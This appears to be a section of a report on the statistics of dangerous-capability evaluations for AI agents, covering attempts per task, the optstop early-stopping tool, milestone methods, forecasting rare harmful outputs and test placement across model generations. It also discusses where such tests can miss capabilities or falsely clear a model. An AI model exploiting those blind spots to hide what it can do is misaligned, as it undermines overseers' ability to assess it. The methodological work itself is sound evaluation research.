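With a fixed budget, evaluators can build more tasks or make more attempts at each one. Let C be the cost of building a task and c the cost of an attempt, including scoring and reading the transcript. With T tasks and m attempts at each, the total cost is T · (C + m · c), and the variance of the measured average success rate is proportional to

[1 + (m − 1) · ρ] / (T · m)

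where ρ is the within-task correlation. For a given total cost, the variance is smallest when

m = √[(C / c) · (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If a task costs $2,000, an attempt costs $50 and ρ is 0.3, this gives 9.7, or about ten attempts per task. The table shows what $100,000 buys at those prices. Its last two columns give the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the model's average success rate across similar tasks if every attempt fails. One column assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution. The other assumes that the model cannot do most tasks and succeeds about a third of the time on the rest.

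| Attempts per task | Tasks | Effective sample size | Upper limit, beta distribution | Upper limit, no chance at most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 46 | 86 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 108 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 28 | 87 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 14 | 46 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Thirty attempts per task look slightly better than ten under the beta distribution and clearly worse under the other assumption. An evaluator who sees only failures can't tell which assumption is right, so ten is the safer choice.

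Evaluators should spend most of any further money on new tasks. Doubling the budget to $200,000 would pay for 80 tasks with ten attempts each, which give as much information as 216 independent attempts. Spending the same money on 60 attempts at each of the original 40 tasks would give only as much as 128, and no number of repeats could raise that above 133. Repeats show more precisely how the model does on those 40 tasks, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on other tasks.

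The best number of attempts per task depends heavily on what tasks and attempts cost. At *SecProbe*'s prices it is about one. For a cyber range that costs $100,000 to build and $100 to attempt, it is 48. *AgentCyberRange* scores agents on three attempts per task, which would be the best number only if a task cost about four times as much as an attempt. Reading transcripts lowers the best number because it makes each attempt more expensive. If tasks cost $2,000 each and reading raises the cost of an attempt from $10 to $60, the best number falls from 22 to nine.

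Evaluators who plan to reuse their tasks should make fewer attempts at each. If ten models will be tested on the same $2,000 task, each model's share of the cost is $200, and the best number of $50 attempts falls to three. The suite should then contain many more tasks. The formula is for claims about similar tasks in general. If the claim concerns only one particular network, there are no other tasks to build, and all the money should go into attempts.

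### optstop

A fixed plan runs as many attempts where the results are already clear as where they are still uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free program from UK AISI that decides where to stop while the test is running. It does this both for repeated attempts at one task and for a whole group of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark.

As results arrive, optstop updates a Bayesian model and calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the success rate with a stated posterior probability (97 per cent by default). It stops when the interval meets either of two conditions:

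- *Narrow*: the interval is narrower than a width the evaluators have chosen. A width of five percentage points puts the estimate within about 2.5 points either way.
- *Stable*: the interval has almost stopped shrinking, so more attempts would add little.

If the interval meets neither condition, the test continues to its planned end. The tasks need to be in random order, because several easy ones at the start could otherwise give a precise but wrong estimate.

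A run of failures also produces a narrow interval, even for a model that would succeed once in a few hundred attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, and makes the stability condition five times stricter. A five-point limit then requires an interval narrower than one point. With a uniform prior and independent attempts, an unbroken run of failures reaches a width of five points after 68 attempts and one point after 348. (optstop's own model is more complicated, so its numbers would differ.)

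Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, one for each combination of three kinds of score and three levels of performance (low, middling and high). In the three pass-or-fail settings, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks, with tight length limits to produce the lower scores. Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all the attempts, recorded where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the score from all the attempts.

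| Kind of score | Attempts saved | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 73% |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% |
| Continuous scale | 93–97% | 95% |

Stopping early changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average. When Pilditch compared results task by task, six of the nine settings met a strict standard of equivalence and the other three were inconclusive. In an analysis that pooled all nine, the overall effect of stopping early was close to zero.

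These savings are measured against a generous plan of 2,000 attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that a smaller plan may save fewer attempts, though cutting even a few can matter when each one is long and expensive. None of the nine settings involved an agent working on a long task, where savings would be most valuable. Evaluators can try the program on their own finished tests before using it to stop a live one.

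### Why precision is not evidence of absence

optstop stops when it has measured the success rate precisely, whether or not the result clears the model. An interval from 3 to 7.9 per cent satisfies a five-point limit but leaves open whether the rate is below a 5 per cent threshold. In the opposite case, 14 straight failures are enough to clear a model against a 20 per cent threshold, yet optstop would normally continue. Pilditch draws the same distinction, between rules that stop when the evidence decides between two hypotheses and rules that stop when an estimate is precise.

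The main experiment also never triggered the fivefold safeguard. In the pass-or-fail setting with the lowest success rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5 per cent of hard maths problems, well above the 1 per cent at which the safeguard starts. optstop would have stopped there after 318 attempts. This shows that it can measure a 5 per cent success rate with few attempts, but not that it can do the same for a model that almost never succeeds.

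Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated pass-or-fail results. In the data with the lowest success rate, 0.65 per cent of attempts succeeded. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7 per cent, about four times the actual rate. With the fivefold factor, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8 per cent. Factors of ten and fifty used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 attempts but made the estimate little more accurate. Stopping later is valuable because a model with a 0.65 per cent success rate has a 46 per cent chance of recording no success in 120 independent attempts, but a 0.3 per cent chance in 910.

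However, Pilditch ran this simulation with the safeguard set to start once the estimate fell below 10 per cent, not the default 1 per cent. The estimate at attempt 120 was 2.7 per cent, so with the default setting the safeguard might not have started before optstop stopped. Evaluators who want this protection should probably set the level well above 1 per cent.

There are three more reasons not to use optstop's interval as a clearance. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. Pilditch also acknowledges that treating repeated attempts as interchangeable overstates how much information they carry. And for numerical reasons, the pass-or-fail model never lets a task's success rate fall below about 0.25 per cent, so it can't support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. (When the true rate was exactly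 zero, the interval never contained it, but that error is on the cautious side.)

Evaluators can save attempts by using optstop to measure what a model can do, then use the saved attempts to test for capabilities they hope to rule out. For those capabilities, a sequential test with a stated risk of false clearance is the better stopping rule.

### Credit for partial progress

Two agents that fail a 32-step attack get the same pass-or-fail score, even if one stopped at step 3 and the other at step 30. Recording the step each agent reached gives more information per attempt, and the savings on continuous scores suggest how much more. Pilditch recommends graded scores over pass or fail where the task allows.

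Even a precise average of partial scores gives a success rate only if evaluators assume that agents that get further are also more likely to finish. That assumption can be wrong. An agent that always stops at step 30 has a high average score and no successes, while one that usually fails at step 3 may occasionally finish. Partial scores are therefore more useful as an early warning, which is how the Frontier Model Forum describes them, than as grounds for clearing a model.

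The milestone method of Phuong and colleagues estimates an agent's success rate on the whole task by multiplying its success rates at the separate milestones. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10 per cent of the time, the estimate is one completion in 10,000 attempts. Direct testing would take about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see one success, but seeing the agent pass any one milestone takes an average of only ten attempts at it. The estimate relies on the same assumptions as the upper limit of 1 in 16,600: the agent can't skip a milestone, and it does no better after reaching one by itself than when evaluators place it there.

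Phuong and colleagues also used *expert best-of-N*. At each step the agent proposes N actions, an expert chooses the most promising, and the evaluators discount the result for that help. If the expert chose one of ten proposals at each of four steps, the simplest discount puts the agent's chance of succeeding unaided at 1 in 10,000. That estimate is right only if none of the other proposals would have worked. If five of the ten would have worked at every step, the agent's real chance is 1 in 16.

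Højmark and colleagues found that the milestone method and expert best-of-N both gave less variable estimates than direct sampling. But the milestone method tended to understate success on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N understated it more severely and on every task. This error is dangerous when deciding whether to clear a model, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

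Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who use milestones to calculate an upper limit instead of an estimate, also worked out how evaluators should divide their attempts among the milestones. The best division depends on which steps an attacker can retry without losing earlier progress. Suppose a task has three steps that an attacker must pass in a row, followed by a fourth that the attacker can retry without losing that progress. With a million attempts, the attacker will almost certainly pass the fourth step even if each try works only once in several thousand, so observing failures there does almost nothing to lower the upper limit. By their formula, limiting the chance of completion to 1 in 10,000, at 97.5 per cent confidence, takes about 2,650 failures at each of the first three steps and none at the fourth. This count leaves out the cost of preparing each starting point, which may be most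 of the total cost for a simulated network.

### Extrapolating to rare successes

Evaluators can also study successes too rare to observe by extrapolating from the attempts that came closest, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a specified harmful output, which can be measurable even when it is far too small for the output to appear in a few samples. They looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as they tried more prompts.

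Their method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a pattern from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. If p is the highest probability found so far, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The first two rows below show a hypothetical case in which −ln p is 12 after 100 prompts and 6 after 1,000. The last two rows are forecasts.

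| Prompts tried | −ln p | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

Evaluators could then use a small test to predict a danger that nobody had yet seen. Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested prompts. If a few unusual prompts work for a different reason from all the others, such as a trick that bypasses the model's training, the tested prompts will not reveal them and the forecast will be too low. The method also requires a measurable probability for each prompt, which is practical for a short answer but much harder for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a live network. If evaluators have only a count of successes for each task and every count is zero, they have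 nothing to extrapolate from.

Extrapolating from runs with small token budgets to runs with large ones has the same weakness. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. In its example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget. At that rate, success would fall to roughly zero at 1 million tokens, so runs at or below that budget would show no trend to extrapolate.

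### Spending on tests over successive models

Evaluators also have to decide which tasks to build for models that don't exist yet. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model of the choice. They place every test on a single scale of danger, y. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level, and a test for a level above the AI model's true one always comes back negative. If the danger threshold is y* and the AI model has reached a higher level y, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

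1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y

Only tests between the threshold and the AI model's true level of danger can show that the model has crossed the threshold. In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With steady but fairly insensitive testing, evaluators have about an 8 per cent chance of not having detected the crossing by the time the danger reaches 10. If sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody paid for harder tests, that chance rises to about 40 per cent.

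The formula also shows why test placement matters. Suppose evaluators have a total sensitivity of 3 to allocate above the threshold. If they put all of it within one unit of the threshold, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a model by the time it is one unit past. If they spread it evenly over five units, they have only a 45 per cent chance by that point and don't reach 95 per cent until the model is five units past.

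Bova and colleagues point out that evaluators who test only at the threshold learn little about how fast models are approaching it, and may cut their testing budget just before they need it. Evaluators who build only tests near the current frontier estimate each new model's level from past results, which tend to be too low, so their tests fall further behind if danger rises faster than expected. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between the two kinds of test.

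AISI's experience with Zero Energy supports this advice. Because the range was ready before any model could solve it, it revealed the new capability as soon as GPT-6 Astra arrived. But the results went from no successes to a success in every completed run, with no warning of the change. Easier ranges would have shown how quickly models were approaching that capability.

Bova and colleagues calculate only a lower limit on danger. They leave the upper limit, which is needed to clear a model, to future work. Their numbers are illustrative. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and concluded that r(y) is hard to infer from real results. Their single scale of danger is also a strong simplification, since a model can be dangerous at hacking and harmless in biology.

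Their warning about delay depends less on these details. Evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time to have the same chance of detecting a crossing, and they have fewer past results to guide the design of those tests. Competition makes this worse because developers racing to release have reasons to keep testing periods short, and a hard task that takes six months to build won't be ready for a model that arrives in two months.
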